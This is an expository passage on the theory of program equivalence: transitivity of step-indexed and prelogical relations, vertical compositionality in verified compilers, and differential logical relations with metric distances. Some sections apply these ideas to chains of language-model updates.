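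Ahmed found neither a proof nor a counterexample for open programs, and she called the transitivity of the Appel-McAllester model an open problem. Appel and McAllester had called their construction a PER (partial equivalence relation) model. A PER is symmetric and transitive but may not be reflexive, so without a proof of transitivity it was unclear whether the name was correct.

Fourteen years later, the same difficulty remained in a closely related model. In *Syntactic logical relations for System F with recursive types and call-by-name semantics*, Schönlank (2020) adapted Ahmed's work to a language that passes inputs to functions before evaluating them. He knew of no proof that his relation was transitive and no counterexample. His relation differs from Appel and McAllester's, so an answer for one would not automatically settle the question for the other.

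Even if the Appel-McAllester relation turned out not to be transitive, the last program in a chain verified with it would still behave like the first. Each program would be contextually equivalent to the next, meaning that the two behave alike in every context, and contextual equivalence is transitive. Appel and McAllester only sketched an argument that logically equivalent programs are contextually equivalent. Ahmed proved this for a slightly different treatment of recursive types.

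However, the prover could not conclude that the step-indexed relation itself relates the original and final programs. This leaves open how to use the two programs as related inputs in a larger proof, because the rule for functions requires inputs related by that relation.

### The typed repair

Ahmed solved this by requiring the right-hand value of every related pair to be well typed. The function λy. true true can then no longer be a right-hand value at type bool → bool, because "true true" has no type.

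The repair works because every well-typed program is logically related to itself at every index (the fundamental lemma). Even if u and u′ are related for only 5 steps, u′ is well typed, so it is related to itself for 41 steps, or for any other number. The prover can then apply B ≤ C at index 41 with u′ on both sides. If the results are functions, the prover chooses a larger index and repeats the argument for their inputs, whose right-hand values are also well typed.

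Ahmed does not require the left-hand value in each pair to be well typed. At a given index, the relation depends on only a limited number of that value's steps, so any later misbehaviour doesn't matter. The right-hand program has no such limit. The complete programs A and B must still both be well typed, and each appears on the right in one direction because logical equivalence requires both A ≤ B and B ≤ A. Requiring the left-hand value to be well typed would make the definition look more symmetric but add work to proofs.

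She also considered limiting the steps of both programs. If B had to finish in fewer than k steps as well, i could not exceed k, and that part of the problem would disappear. But the relation would become too strict. Suppose A finishes in 2 steps. At k = 3, B would have to finish in fewer than 3 steps, so B could not be slower than A. Logical equivalence also requires B ≤ A, so A could not be slower than B either, and the two programs would have to take the same number of steps.

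A relation like that would reject almost every optimisation. Ahmed suggests using it to check that a program's running time does not leak secret information. She also reports that giving the right-hand program its own index leads to the same result.

Defining equivalence as approximation in both directions helps because, if two relations are transitive, so is the relation that holds when both do. *Graduality from Embedding-projection Pairs (Extended Version)* notes this and uses a similar idea for gradual typing, in which a language checks some types before a program runs and others while it runs. In that paper, A approximates B if, in every context, either A produces an error or the two programs behave alike. The obvious step-indexed version of this relation isn't clearly transitive either. The paper splits it into two relations, one that allows for a left-hand program that runs forever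 and one that allows for a right-hand program that does. An argument like the one for ordinary approximation then proves each relation transitive.

### An untyped relation that is transitive

Untyped step-indexed relations can be transitive, so the absence of types does not by itself explain why the proof fails, even though adding types repairs it. Pitts's tutorial *Step-Indexed Biorthogonality* constructs a step-indexed relation for an untyped language of recursive functions and proves that it coincides with contextual approximation, which is transitive.

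Pitts compares programs through the work that remains after they finish. In the calculation (2 + 3) × 4, for example, the work waiting for the result of 2 + 3 is "multiply by 4". He represents this pending work as a frame stack. Biorthogonality is a way to build a relation on programs by testing against such stacks:

- Two stacks E and E′ are related for n steps if, for every m ≤ n and all values v and v′ related for m steps, E′ finishes when given v′ whenever E finishes within m steps when given v.
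- Two programs e and e′ are related for n steps if, for every m ≤ n and all stacks E and E′ related for m steps, e′ finishes with E′ whenever e finishes with E within m steps.

The name refers to this double test, from values to stacks and then from stacks back to programs. Pitts defines related functions much as Ahmed does, by giving them inputs related for fewer steps. He also counts only the left program's steps, so the right program may take 40 steps when the limit is 5.

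To prove that the relation is transitive, Pitts compares it with the simpler CIU preorder, short for "closed instantiations of uses". A program e is below e′ in this preorder if every stack that finishes with e also finishes with e′. For open programs, this must hold whenever the same closed values replace the variables on both sides. The preorder has no step limit, and it is transitive for the same reason as contextual equivalence, because comparing e with e′ and e′ with e″ involves the same tests. Pitts shows in three stages that the preorder coincides with the step-indexed relation.

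1. Every program, value and stack is related to itself at every index. This is the fundamental lemma for his language, and he proves it by induction on the structure of programs, without using types.
2. If e and e′ are related at every index, then e is below e′ in the CIU preorder. Suppose a stack E finishes with e in n steps. E is related to itself for n steps, so E also finishes with e′.
3. If e is related to e′, and e′ is below e″ in the CIU preorder, then e is related to e″. When e finishes with E within the limit, e′ finishes with the related stack E′. The same stack E′ must then finish with e″, however long that takes.

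Together, these stages remove the obstacle in Ahmed's proof. Suppose A[u] finishes with its stack within 5 steps, while B[u′] needs 40 steps to finish with the related stack. Stage 2 converts the relation between B and C into a comparison with no step limit, so C[u′] must also finish with that stack, even though B[u′] needs more than 5 steps.

For open programs, stage 2 relies on every closed value being related to itself at every index. Ahmed needed to know this about u′. It holds in Pitts's language because every closed value is a function, so any value can be applied to any other without getting stuck. In the Appel-McAllester model, a value such as λy. true true can appear in a related pair at a type it doesn't have, and it need not be related to itself at that type. The difficulty therefore comes from sorting pairs by type without checking that the values have those types.

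The same reasoning suggests that this obstacle can be overcome without biorthogonality. In Pitts's language, Ahmed could have used u′ on both sides in her original argument, because the fundamental lemma covers every value. Biorthogonality helps by making the relation easier to match with contextual equivalence, which is already known to be transitive. *Graduality from Embedding-projection Pairs (Extended Version)* describes this indirect route as a common way to establish transitivity. Ahmed counted biorthogonality among the complex machinery that step-indexing avoids, while Pitts argues that biorthogonality simplifies the proofs.

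## How types restore transitivity, and where composition still fails

Ahmed's repair relied on the fundamental lemma, by which every well-typed program is related to itself. In the simpler case without step counts, the lemma makes a relation within one language transitive at every type if it is transitive at the simplest types. The argument fails when the versions in a chain belong to different languages or systems.

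### Building a relation type by type

A logical relation starts with a relation on each base type, such as whole numbers or truth values, and extends to pairs component by component. Dal Lago, Hoshino and Pistone (2026), in *On the Metric Nature of (Differential) Logical Relations*, state the function rule without step counts: t and s are related at type σ → τ if t(p) is related to s(q) at τ for all p and q with p related to q at σ.

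If numbers are related when they are equal, the functions x + x and 2 × x are related at type int → int. Two programs of type (int → int) → int are related if they return equal numbers when given related functions. For example, the program that applies its input function to 3 returns 6 for both x + x and 2 × x.

The function rule constrains what a function does with its inputs because a weaker condition would not support a proof. Ahmed's lecture notes illustrate this with the claim that every well-typed program in a simple language finishes. A direct proof fails when one program is applied to another. Knowing that the function finishes as λx. e and the input finishes as v is not enough to show that e finishes with v in place of x. The proof succeeds if the definition of a "good" function also requires it to turn good inputs into good results.

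The proof of the fundamental lemma is by induction on how a program is built. If f and p are each related to themselves, the function rule makes f(p) related to itself. For λx. e, substituting related inputs into two copies of e gives related results, by the case already proved for e. The language's built-in operations need separate checks. If the relation on numbers is "at most", so that 3 is related to 5, addition passes because larger inputs give larger sums. Negation fails because −3 is not at most −5, so the lemma is false for this relation in a language with built-in negation.

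### Lifting transitivity to functions

A preorder is a relation that is reflexive and transitive. Dal Lago and colleagues show that if the relations on base types are preorders and the fundamental lemma holds, the relation is a preorder at every type. For pairs, the proof checks each component separately. For functions, suppose the relation is already transitive at τ, and that t is related to s and s to u at σ → τ. Let p be related to q at σ. We must show that t(p) is related to u(q).

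1. Since p is a well-typed program, it is related to itself (fundamental lemma).
2. Since t is related to s, t(p) is related to s(p).
3. Since s is related to u, s(p) is related to u(q).
4. By transitivity at τ, t(p) is related to u(q).

Without step 1, the prover could still relate t(p) to s(q) and s(p) to u(q), but the middle results, s(q) and s(p), might differ. Using p on both sides of the first comparison makes both of them s(p).

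Step 1 needs the lemma when p is a function or contains one, but not when p is a plain number, because the relation on numbers is reflexive by assumption. The lemma also makes the relation reflexive at σ → τ, since t is related to itself exactly when it turns related inputs into related results. This gives step 1 for programs that take t as an input.

Lifting a relation to function types can't make it transitive if it wasn't transitive at the base types. A tolerance such as "differs by at most 1" stays intransitive at function types. The fundamental lemma also fails for it, because doubling turns the related inputs 3 and 4 into 6 and 8, which are not related. Types can repair the proof that failed because of step counts, but they don't stop tolerances from adding up. To handle that accumulation, researchers replace the yes-or-no relation with a distance.

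### Quasi-reflexivity is enough

Step 1 concerns only inputs p that are related to some q. The proof therefore works under a weaker condition, quasi-reflexivity, which requires p to be related to itself only if it is related to some q.

Any symmetric and transitive relation is quasi-reflexive. If p is related to q, then q is related to p by symmetry, so p is related to itself by transitivity. The proof that the function rule preserves partial equivalence relations therefore does not need the fundamental lemma.

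For a one-way relation, quasi-reflexivity can hold at base types but fail for functions. An example is the relation "at most" on the values 0 and 1. The function that swaps 0 and 1 is related to the function that always returns 1, since no result exceeds 1. But the swap function is not related to itself, because it turns the related inputs 0 and 1 into 1 and 0, and 1 is not at most 0.

Dal Lago and colleagues solve this by adding a condition to the function rule. For t to be related to s, t(p) must be related to t(q) as well as to s(q) whenever p is related to q. Any function that is related to something then maps related inputs to related outputs, so quasi-reflexivity and transitivity carry over to every type without the lemma. The swapping function is no longer related to anything.

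### A chain across three systems

So far, every version has belonged to one language, with one relation at each type. But a compiler translates a program from one language to another, and a programmer may change how a program represents its data. Suppose R relates system A to system B, and S relates B to C. Their composite relates a to c if R relates a to some b in B and S relates that same b to c.

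The earlier proof no longer works because p belongs to A, so R can't relate p to itself. The prover instead needs an input from B between p and q, which may not exist. *Compositional Optimizations for CertiCoq* (Paraskevopoulou, Li and Appel, 2021) identifies this missing input as the reason such proofs get stuck for compilers that pass through several languages.

A small example shows that the conclusion can be false, not just hard to prove. Each system has one base type:

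- A = {a0, a1, a2}, B = {b0, b1} and C = {c0}.
- R relates a0 to b0 and a1 to b1. S relates b0 to c0.

The versions F, G and H each take a function from their own system to itself and return one of that system's values. F(φ) is a2 if φ(a1) = a2, and a0 otherwise. G always returns b0, and H always returns c0.

1. F is related to G. If φ is related to ψ, then φ(a1) must be related to ψ(b1), because a1 is related to b1. Since R relates a2 to nothing, φ(a1) can't be a2. So F(φ) = a0, which is related to G(ψ) = b0.
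2. G is related to H because b0 is related to c0, whatever the inputs.
3. The composite of R and S relates only a0 to c0. Let f(a0) = a0 and f(a1) = f(a2) = a2, and let h(c0) = c0. Then f and h are related over the composite, because the only related inputs, a0 and c0, give a0 and c0.
4. F(f) = a2 and H(h) = c0, which are not related, so F is not related to H.

The composite places no condition on f(a1), because b1, the only value related to a1, is not related to anything in C. For a function g from B to B to lie between f and h, g(b1) would have to be related to f(a1) = a2, but R relates a2 to nothing, so no such g exists. This means f could not have appeared in the comparison of F with G, which is why the problem did not show up in either neighbour comparison.

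This failure occurs only with programs that take functions as inputs. For functions on plain data, if the composite relation relates a to c, then by definition there is an input b such that a is related to b and b is related to c. The neighbour comparisons then give F(a) related to G(b) and G(b) related to H(c), so the composite relates F(a) to H(c).

Composition can also fail in the opposite way, when two functions are related over the composite but no middle function connects them. Honsell and Sannella, in *Pre-logical Relations*, give an example in which an input type of the middle system has only one member. A middle function connecting the two outer functions would have to return two different outputs for that member.

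### Prelogical relations

Honsell and Sannella found this troubling because programmers often refine a program in stages, for example by replacing sets with lists, and then lists with a more efficient structure. In practice the stages combine without difficulty, but logical relations could not explain why.

Honsell and Sannella's solution, published in *Prelogical relations* (2002), weakens the function rule. In a logical relation, two functions are related if and only if they turn related inputs into related results. In a prelogical relation, related functions must still do this, but functions that do it have to be related only if the same program defines both.

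Honsell and Sannella prove that prelogical relations are exactly the families of relations for which the fundamental lemma holds. Here the lemma covers two systems: running one program in both, with related inputs, gives related results. This gives a short proof that the composite of two prelogical relations is prelogical:

1. Take a program M with a free variable, and let a and c be related by the composite. By definition, some b lies between them.
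2. By the lemma for R, M with a is related to M with b. By the lemma for S, M with b is related to M with c.
3. So M with a is related to M with c by the composite. The lemma therefore holds for the composite, which makes it prelogical.

In the example above, the composite relates F to H because G lies between them. No function on B lies between f and h, so the composite doesn't relate them, and the inputs that separated F from H therefore no longer count.

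When the language has no built-in operations, the relations on base types determine only one logical relation at every type, but they usually allow many prelogical ones. Checking that two functions turn related inputs into related results therefore doesn't prove that they are prelogically related. The prover must specify which functions are related and show that the choice respects application, the built-in operations and the combinators K and S, defined by K x y = x and S x y z = (x z)(y z). All other programs can be built from these.

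Prelogical relations weaken logical relations only as much as closure under composition requires for Henkin models, a standard class in which functions that agree on every input are equal. Honsell and Sannella show that every prelogical relation between two such models is a composite of three logical relations. Any class that contains the logical relations and is closed under composition must therefore contain all the prelogical ones.

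Prelogical relations can also establish equivalences that logical relations can't. Honsell and Sannella describe two systems with a built-in operation that takes a function on numbers. In one system the operation always returns 0, while in the other it returns 1 if the function is not computable and 0 otherwise. No program can detect the difference, because programs can only build computable functions. A logical relation that is equality on numbers can't connect the systems, because the operation's results would also have to match on non-computable functions. A prelogical relation can connect them because it can leave those functions out.

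In *Lax Logical Relations*, Plotkin, Power and colleagues use category theory to arrive at the same relations for Henkin models. Their version keeps the rule for pairs but doesn't require the rule for functions.

### Compilers as chains of exact refinements

A compiler with several passes produces a chain of versions, and each pass must preserve behaviour exactly. The usual standard is refinement, which means the compiled program can do only what the source program could have done. For complete programs, refinement is transitive because it is an inclusion between sets of behaviours.

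Separate compilation makes this harder. Programmers often compile modules one at a time, sometimes with different compilers, and link them afterwards. Contextual equivalence doesn't apply directly, because the same context can't hold both a source module and a machine-code module. Researchers therefore want a relation between modules that is horizontally compositional, so that linking related modules gives related programs, and vertically compositional, so that proofs for successive passes combine into a proof for the whole compiler. Logical relations are horizontally compositional but generally not vertically compositional when the passes change language, because there may be no input in the intermediate language that is related to both the source and target inputs.

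In *The Marriage of Bisimulations and Kripke Logical Relations*, Hur, Dreyer and colleagues (2012) supply that input with relation transition systems, a method that separates two kinds of knowledge about which programs are equivalent. Local knowledge consists of the pairs that a proof must verify. Global knowledge consists of all pairs that the surrounding program might supply as equivalent inputs. A proof must work for every global knowledge consistent with its local knowledge, and it cannot rely on any assumptions about functions from elsewhere. Global knowledge can even include the number 4 and the value "true" as a pair of equivalent functions.

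A proof can't depend on what is inside these unknown functions, so it must cover programs that call them. Two programs count as related if both run forever, if both return related values, or if both call unknown functions that are related in the global knowledge, with related inputs, and then continue in related ways.

Suppose one proof relates e1 to e2 and another relates e2 to e3. The surrounding program supplies functions f1 and f3 as equivalent inputs to e1 and e3, and the prover needs an input for e2.

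1. The prover gives e2 a number that encodes the pair (f1, f3). The first proof must accept f1 and this number as equivalent, and the second must accept the number and f3, because neither may assume anything about outside functions.
2. Each pair has its own number, so going through the numbers recovers the original pairs and no others.
3. If e2 tries to call the number as a function, it gets stuck. This rules out a mismatch in which one proof relies on e2 returning a value and the other on e2 calling an unknown function.

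Ahmed restored transitivity by excluding ill-typed values, which this proof deliberately introduces. Hur and colleagues doubted that her approach would suit compilers, because the languages used in their later stages may have no types. Their paper studies a single language, but they designed the method to extend to several.

The method can't prove that f is equivalent to λx. f(x), although the two give the same result for every input. Global knowledge may relate some function to f without also relating it to λx. f(x). Many compiler passes use the rule that treats the two as equivalent, and Hur and colleagues suspected that there might be a fundamental trade-off between this rule and transitivity. Paraskevopoulou and colleagues report that later adjustments to the method made the rule available.

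*Pilsner* (Neis, Hur and colleagues, 2015) extended the method to programs in different languages. Pilsner is a compiler that translates a functional language with mutable memory into a simplified assembly language, through an intermediate language where it performs optimisations such as removing unused code. Neis and colleagues proved that the correctness proofs for these stages combine, however many optimisation passes the compiler runs. The compiled code also links safely with the output of Zwickel, a simpler compiler with no intermediate language, and with a handwritten module that rewrites its own instructions as it runs. The project took several person-years and more than 55,000 lines in the proof assistant Coq.

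Paraskevopoulou and colleagues obtained vertical compositionality with less work for CertiCoq, a compiler from Coq's own language to C. They prove each pass correct with an ordinary step-indexed relation, which need not be transitive. For the whole chain of passes, they use the composite of these relations, which need not be a logical relation itself. As with prelogical relations, a middle program always exists, because each pass produces one. Composition preserves both compatibility with linking and the guarantee about complete programs. The definitions and proofs for this part take about 800 lines.

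Two modules can go through different numbers of optimisation passes. Since every program is related to itself, the prover can extend the shorter chain with passes that change nothing. But all modules must go through the same sequence of languages. This would exclude combining compilers such as Pilsner and Zwickel, only one of which uses an intermediate language.

Another weakness of ordinary step-indexed relations is that they constrain the compiled program only if the source program finishes, so a faulty pass could turn an endless loop into a program that returns a result. Paraskevopoulou and colleagues rule this out by also relating the numbers of steps the two programs take. *CertiCoq-Wasm* (2025) added a verified backend that produces WebAssembly, a low-level language that web browsers can run.

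### What a neural network lacks

These methods require every version in the chain, and all code that uses those versions, to respect the relation. A type system can guarantee this for conventional programs. For example, with the two versions of a stack described earlier, the type checker can reject any code that accesses the stack's internals instead of using its interface. Then no accepted program can depend on which version it uses.

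A language model also has a type in a limited sense, because it is a function from texts to probability distributions over texts. If the relation on texts is equality, the function rule requires exact equivalence, which any retraining will probably break.

A developer might try a looser relation on texts, such as "means the same". In the most favourable case, each version always gives the same reply to a given prompt, and sameness of meaning is an exact equivalence relation. In practice, small changes in wording can add up to a change in meaning. Under these favourable assumptions, the function rule relates versions v and w if v(p) means the same as w(q) whenever p means the same as q.

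The resulting relation is transitive but may not relate any models. Suppose a model version v refuses a request in one wording and carries it out in another. Then v is not related to itself, so by quasi-reflexivity it is not related to any other version. If every version in a chain is this sensitive to wording, the relation is transitive on that chain only because no two versions are related.

Code that uses a model can break the relation too. A script might act differently when a reply has more than a hundred letters, so two replies with the same meaning could lead to different actions. A type checker could prevent this only if replies had a type whose operations all gave equivalent results for replies with the same meaning, but users and their software receive replies as ordinary text.

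Chains of model updates lack a type discipline that every version and context provably respects. The fundamental lemma follows from the rules for building programs. A neural network is also a program, built from simple numerical operations such as addition and multiplication. But the structure of these operations doesn't ensure that a model treats two wordings alike, because that also depends on its trained parameters.

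Dal Lago and colleagues provide part of such a discipline for numerical programs. In their typed language, real numbers are a base type, and every well-typed program comes with a bound on how much an error in its input can change its output. If the language included the operations a neural network uses, the same approach could in principle cover a network with fixed parameters. The bound would apply to the numbers the network computes, though, and a small change in those numbers can still turn a refusal into compliance.

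## Distances between programs that take inputs and run inside larger systems

A distance between two functions has to combine the gaps between their outputs on all possible inputs. The usual choice is the largest gap on any input, called the worst-case distance. Dal Lago, Gavazzo and Yoshimizu (2019), in *Differential Logical Relations Part I*, show that this can work badly by comparing the identity function, which returns x, with the sine function. At x = 0.1, the two differ by less than 0.0002. At x = 100, they differ by more than 100, and the gap keeps growing because the sine stays between −1 and 1. The worst-case distance is therefore infinite, yet a programmer whose system only handles angles close to zero can safely replace the sine of x with x.

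The worst-case distance is just as uninformative for versions of a language model. If two versions give completely different replies to a single prompt, their total variation distance is at its maximum, even if no user ever sends that prompt. A single number also doesn't reflect what the surrounding system does with the output.

### How a context magnifies a difference

Suppose version v of a model always replies "continue" to a status check, while version w replies "stop" with probability 0.005. Their total variation distance on this prompt is 0.005. A program runs the check 200 times and shuts down if any reply is "stop". The program never shuts down with v, but with w it gets through all 200 calls with probability 0.995²⁰⁰, or about 0.37, so it shuts down about 63% of the time.

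This calculation assumes that the calls are independent. If the software stored the first reply and reused it, the difference would stay at 0.5%.

The nε bound for updates also applies to calls. If each call adds a difference of at most 0.5 percentage points, 20 calls can produce a difference of at most 10 points. The actual figure is about 9.5. For 200 calls the bound is 100 points, which is uninformative because no difference can be larger. If each of n updates moves the model by at most ε on every prompt and a task makes m independent calls, the bound is mnε. For a task with 200 calls, ten updates of 0.05 percentage points each are enough to bring the bound to 100 points.

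### Sensitivity as part of a type

A function f is r-sensitive if it magnifies distances by a factor of at most r:

d(f(x), f(y)) ≤ r · d(x, y)

Reed and Pierce's *Distance Makes the Types Grow Stronger* (2010) made this number part of a function's type, so a type checker can work it out. Their aim was differential privacy, a guarantee that one person's record has a negligible effect on the results published from a database.

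*A Semantic Account of Metric Preservation* (Azevedo de Amorim, Gaboardi and colleagues, 2017) explains the rules of the resulting language, which later became known as Fuzz. The type checker records how sensitive an expression is to each of its variables. If an expression uses a variable twice, the sensitivities add, so x + x is 2-sensitive in x. Passing that result to a 3-sensitive function multiplies the two sensitivities, giving 6. The main theorem, metric preservation, guarantees that a program never magnifies a difference by more than its type allows.

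The theorem also covers contexts, since they are programs too. If C is r-sensitive in what fills its hole, then d(C[M], C[N]) ≤ r · d(M, N). A context that adds up the results of 200 calls has r = 200. After n updates of at most ε each, the system's output has changed by at most rnε, and the system's developer has to work out r only once.

Fuzz measures the distance between functions by their worst-case difference, so the sine and the identity are still infinitely far apart. It also treats the two outcomes of an either-or choice as infinitely far apart, so a test such as "is the score above 0.5?" has no finite sensitivity. Scripts that act on a model's score often contain such tests, and a single one is enough to lose the guarantee.

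A program's sensitivity also depends on how the distance between numbers is measured. Squaring has no finite sensitivity under the ordinary distance, since the squares of x and x + 1 differ by 2x + 1, which has no upper limit. *Type-Based Approaches to Rounding Error Analysis* (2025) instead uses relative precision, under which squaring is 2-sensitive. Two inputs that are 1% apart have squares about 2% apart, whatever their size.

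### Contexts that copy a program

Fuzz keeps r finite by counting how often a program uses its input. Without that count, one could define the distance between two programs as the largest difference that any context can produce. Crubillé and Dal Lago (2017), in *Metric Reasoning About λ-Terms*, study this contextual distance for programs that make random choices:

δ(M, N) = the supremum, over all contexts C, of |P(C[M] finishes) − P(C[N] finishes)|

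It satisfies the triangle inequality, and it is zero exactly when M and N are contextually equivalent.

Contexts that can copy their input can amplify small differences between programs. Suppose M always finishes, while N runs forever with probability ε > 0 and finishes otherwise. A context that runs n copies of its input one after another always finishes when given M, but when given N it finishes with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ, which falls towards zero as n grows. The contextual distance between M and N is therefore 1, however small ε is. Crubillé and Dal Lago say that the distance trivialises if it is either 0 or 1 for every pair of programs that contexts can copy.

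They prove that this happens under either of two conditions:

- **Every program finishes with probability 1.** The observer then looks at how often the result is "true". If two programs return "true" with different probabilities, a context can run many copies, count the results and decide which program it has. For example, if one model refuses a request 98% of the time and another 97%, a context can ask 10,000 times and return "true" if it gets at least 9,750 refusals. It returns "true" almost always for the first model and almost never for the second.
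- **Contexts can run copies in parallel and continue as soon as one finishes.** A program that finishes half the time then has a probability of 1 − (½)ⁿ of finishing at least once in n copies, which approaches 1. A program that never finishes stays at 0.

If neither condition holds, copying alone doesn't always make the distance trivial. In a language where some programs run forever and contexts can only wait for one copy at a time, a program that never finishes and one that finishes half the time stay exactly ½ apart. Running extra copies doesn't increase the distance, because the context hangs as soon as it waits for one that never finishes.

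Copying can still magnify other differences in that language. If two programs finish with probabilities 0.98 and 0.97, the probabilities that 40 copies run in turn all finish are about 0.45 and 0.30, so a gap of one percentage point grows to at least 15. Crubillé and Dal Lago report no easy way to tell how far such magnification can go.

A deployed language model with a limit on reply length always finishes, and its users can call it repeatedly, so it resembles the languages in the first condition. If two versions have even slightly different reply probabilities on one prompt, some program that calls them often enough can tell them apart almost every time. For any ε below 1, "within ε in every context" is then transitive, but only because it has become exact equivalence.

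A useful contextual distance therefore needs a limit on copying. Crubillé and Dal Lago earlier studied languages with no copying in *Metric Reasoning about λ-Terms: the Affine Case* (2015). They described allowing a bounded number of copies as the real challenge, because it would bring the theory closer to the computational indistinguishability that cryptographers use. For a developer, the bound might be the largest number of calls one task can make.

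### Distances that are themselves functions

Another solution is to put more information into the distance. Westbrook and Chaudhuri proposed describing the difference between two programs by a third program, which takes an input and returns the size of the difference there. The 2019 paper turned this idea into differential logical relations, which define distances type by type:

- Two real numbers are within a if they differ by at most a.
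- The distance between two pairs is a pair of distances, one for each component.
- The distance between two functions is a function d. It takes an input p and an input error a, and returns a bound on the output error. Functions t and s are within d if, whenever p and q are within a, t(p) and s(q) are within d(p, a), and so are t(q) and s(p).

The definition includes an input error because two versions in a larger system may receive different inputs. If an update also changes the component that prepares the input, the old version receives p and the new one receives a slightly different q.

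For the sine and the identity, d(x, a) = a + |x − sin x| satisfies the definition. If r and s differ by at most a, then

|sin r − s| ≤ |sin r − r| + |r − s| ≤ |sin r − r| + a.

The other half of the condition holds because taking the sine of two numbers never increases the difference between them. With no input error, d is less than 0.0002 at x = 0.1 and more than 100 at x = 100, so it shows that the functions are close near zero and far apart elsewhere.

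The fundamental lemma takes a new form here. Instead of relating every program to itself outright, it provides a distance from every program to itself. For a context, this self-distance is a formula for the effect of replacing one component with another. Take a context that applies a function to a fixed number θ and then applies it again to the result. If g is the old function and h is the distance from g to the new one, the formula is

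F(g, h) = h(g(θ), h(θ, 0)).

The inner call has no input error and produces an output error of h(θ, 0). The outer call receives g(θ) with that error. If θ = 0.1 and the identity replaces the sine, the inner error is about 0.00017 and the total is about 0.00033, which matches the true difference at this precision. F depends only on the context, so the developer can derive it once and reuse it for every later version of the function.

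### The triangle inequality

The 2019 definition gave only a very weak triangle inequality. Dal Lago and colleagues obtained a proper one in *On the Metric Nature of (Differential) Logical Relations* (2025, extended in 2026) by carrying over the condition they added to the ordinary function rule. Here that condition replaces the one on t(q) and s(p), and requires t(p) to be within d(p, a) of t(q). In the extended version, d must also never decrease as the input error grows.

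As before, the condition ensures quasi-reflexivity, which means that if t is within d of any function, it is also within d of itself. The triangle inequality then follows much as transitivity did for ordinary logical relations. Suppose t and s are within d of each other, and s and u are within e of each other. We must show that t and u are within d + e of each other. Let p and q be inputs within a of each other.

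1. By quasi-reflexivity at the input type, p is within a of itself.
2. Since t and s are within d, t(p) is within d(p, a) of s(p).
3. Since s and u are within e, s(p) is within e(p, a) of u(q).
4. By the triangle inequality at the output type, t(p) is within d(p, a) + e(p, a) of u(q).

The rule also requires t(p) and t(q) to be within d(p, a) + e(p, a). They are already within d(p, a), and a larger bound is always allowed. The inequality therefore holds at every type.

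### A chain of three functions

Suppose a program estimates a cost, and each update raises its estimates by 10%. The versions are v0(x) = x, v1(x) = 1.1x and v2(x) = 1.21x. For any y within a of x, the largest gap between v0(x) and v1(y) is 0.1|x| + 1.1a. The output of v0 changes by at most a between x and y, which is smaller, so this gap is the distance from v0 to v1. The same calculation gives a distance of 0.11|x| + 1.21a from v1 to v2.

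The triangle inequality adds the two and gives 0.21|x| + 2.31a. This bound is valid but larger than necessary, because it counts the input error in both comparisons. Step 1 of the proof allows p to be at a distance of a from itself, but a real number's distance from itself is zero. With an error of zero in step 2, the first comparison contributes only 0.1|x|, and the total falls to 0.21|x| + 1.21a, which is exactly the distance from v0 to v2. For x = 10 and a = 0.5, the general rule gives 3.255 and the tighter one gives 2.705.

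The general rule overestimates the distance by more as the chain gets longer. After ten such updates, it gives about 1.59|x| + 17.5a, while the true distance is about 1.59|x| + 2.59a. An evaluator can avoid the excess by comparing neighbouring versions on identical inputs, adding up those distances, and then adding once the most that the latest version's output can change when its input is off by up to a. The total bounds the distance between v0(x) and vn(y) whenever x and y are within a of each other.

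When the inputs are themselves functions, the shortcut has to be adjusted, because a function's distance from itself is usually not zero. Dal Lago and colleagues prove a rule that works at every type. If the distance from t to s can be written as d + σ, where σ is the self-distance of the middle program s, then σ can be dropped before adding the distance from s to u. In the example, v1's self-distance is 1.1a, so 0.1|x| + 1.1a becomes 0.1|x|, and the total is again 0.21|x| + 1.21a.

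Subtracting the middle program's self-distance at a single input and error can give too small a bound, though. Suppose t always returns 1, s returns |x| and u returns x. At x = 0 with an input error of 2, the distance from t to s is 1, the distance from s to u is 2 and the self-distance of s is 2. Subtraction gives 1 + 2 − 2 = 1, but the distance from t to u is 3, because u(−2) = −2. The rule avoids this mistake because the same d has to work for every input error, including zero, where t and s already differ by 1.

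### Why a program is not at distance zero from itself

Dal Lago and colleagues call their distances quasi-quasi-metrics, with one "quasi" for the loss of symmetry and the other for the weakening of reflexivity to quasi-reflexivity. The triangle inequality still holds, but only constant functions have a self-distance of zero. The identity function, for example, has a self-distance of a because it passes on an input error of a unchanged.

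Self-distance therefore measures how strongly a program responds to changes in its input. By quasi-reflexivity, the distance from the old version to the new one is at least the old version's self-distance. Suppose an evaluator asks the two versions differently worded questions and finds that their scores differ by up to 0.3. If the same rewording changes the old version's score by 0.3, the result is no evidence that the update changed anything.

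The 2019 paper shows that ordinary logical relations, which express exact equivalence, correspond to distances that turn zero input error into zero output error, rather than to a distance of zero. Two equivalent versions of a function on numbers therefore agree whenever they receive the same input, though their outputs may change when that input does.

The distance is no longer symmetric, so the direction of the comparison matters. The version named first receives x exactly, while the other may receive any input within the error. At x = 10 with an input error of 0.5, that means anything from 9.5 to 10.5. The distance from v0 to v1 is then 1.55, but the distance from v1 to v0 is 1.5, because v1 magnifies the input error and v0 doesn't. To use the triangle inequality along a chain, the evaluator has to measure every step in the same direction.

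### No coarsest distance

Contextual equivalence is the coarsest reasonable program equivalence, meaning it relates every pair of programs that any other reasonable equivalence relates. It is a common standard because any two programs that a sound proof method shows to be equivalent are also contextually equivalent. A distance with the same role would have to be no larger than any other reasonable distance for every pair of programs.

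Dal Lago and colleagues studied differential prelogical relations, which they named after the prelogical relations of Honsell and Sannella. Each is a family of quasi-quasi-metrics, one for each type, that matches ordinary distance on real numbers and obeys the fundamental lemma. They give inference rules that generate the finest such relation, which assigns the largest distances. But they prove that no coarsest one exists for a small language with no built-in functions on numbers.

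In that language, a program from numbers to numbers can only return its input or a constant. The proof uses two distances. One compares programs only on inputs that the language can define. The other allows every mathematical function as an input, including 2x, which the language cannot define. No reasonable distance is coarser than the first, so a coarsest distance would have to be the first. But the second is smaller in at least one case, so no coarsest distance exists.

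Checking more inputs can make some distances smaller when programs take other programs as inputs, even though one would expect it only to make distances larger. Let O be the program that takes a function and always returns 0, and let Z be the one that returns the function's value at 0. For some bound D, Z is within D of O if the comparison uses only definable functions, but only O itself is within D of O if the comparison uses all functions. Now let J be the program that applies its input to the constant function 1, so J(O) = 0 and J(Z) = 1. Under the restricted distance, J turns two close inputs into results that are 1 apart. Under the unrestricted distance, J's self-distance at O and D is 0 because no other input is within D of O.

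Dal Lago and colleagues also give an informal reason why a contextual distance may be hard to define. The effect of a change depends on the context, so defining such a distance would first require distances between contexts. But contexts contain programs, so those distances would depend on the one being defined. They contrast this with linear languages, which restrict copying and whose program metrics form a lattice, as program equivalences do.

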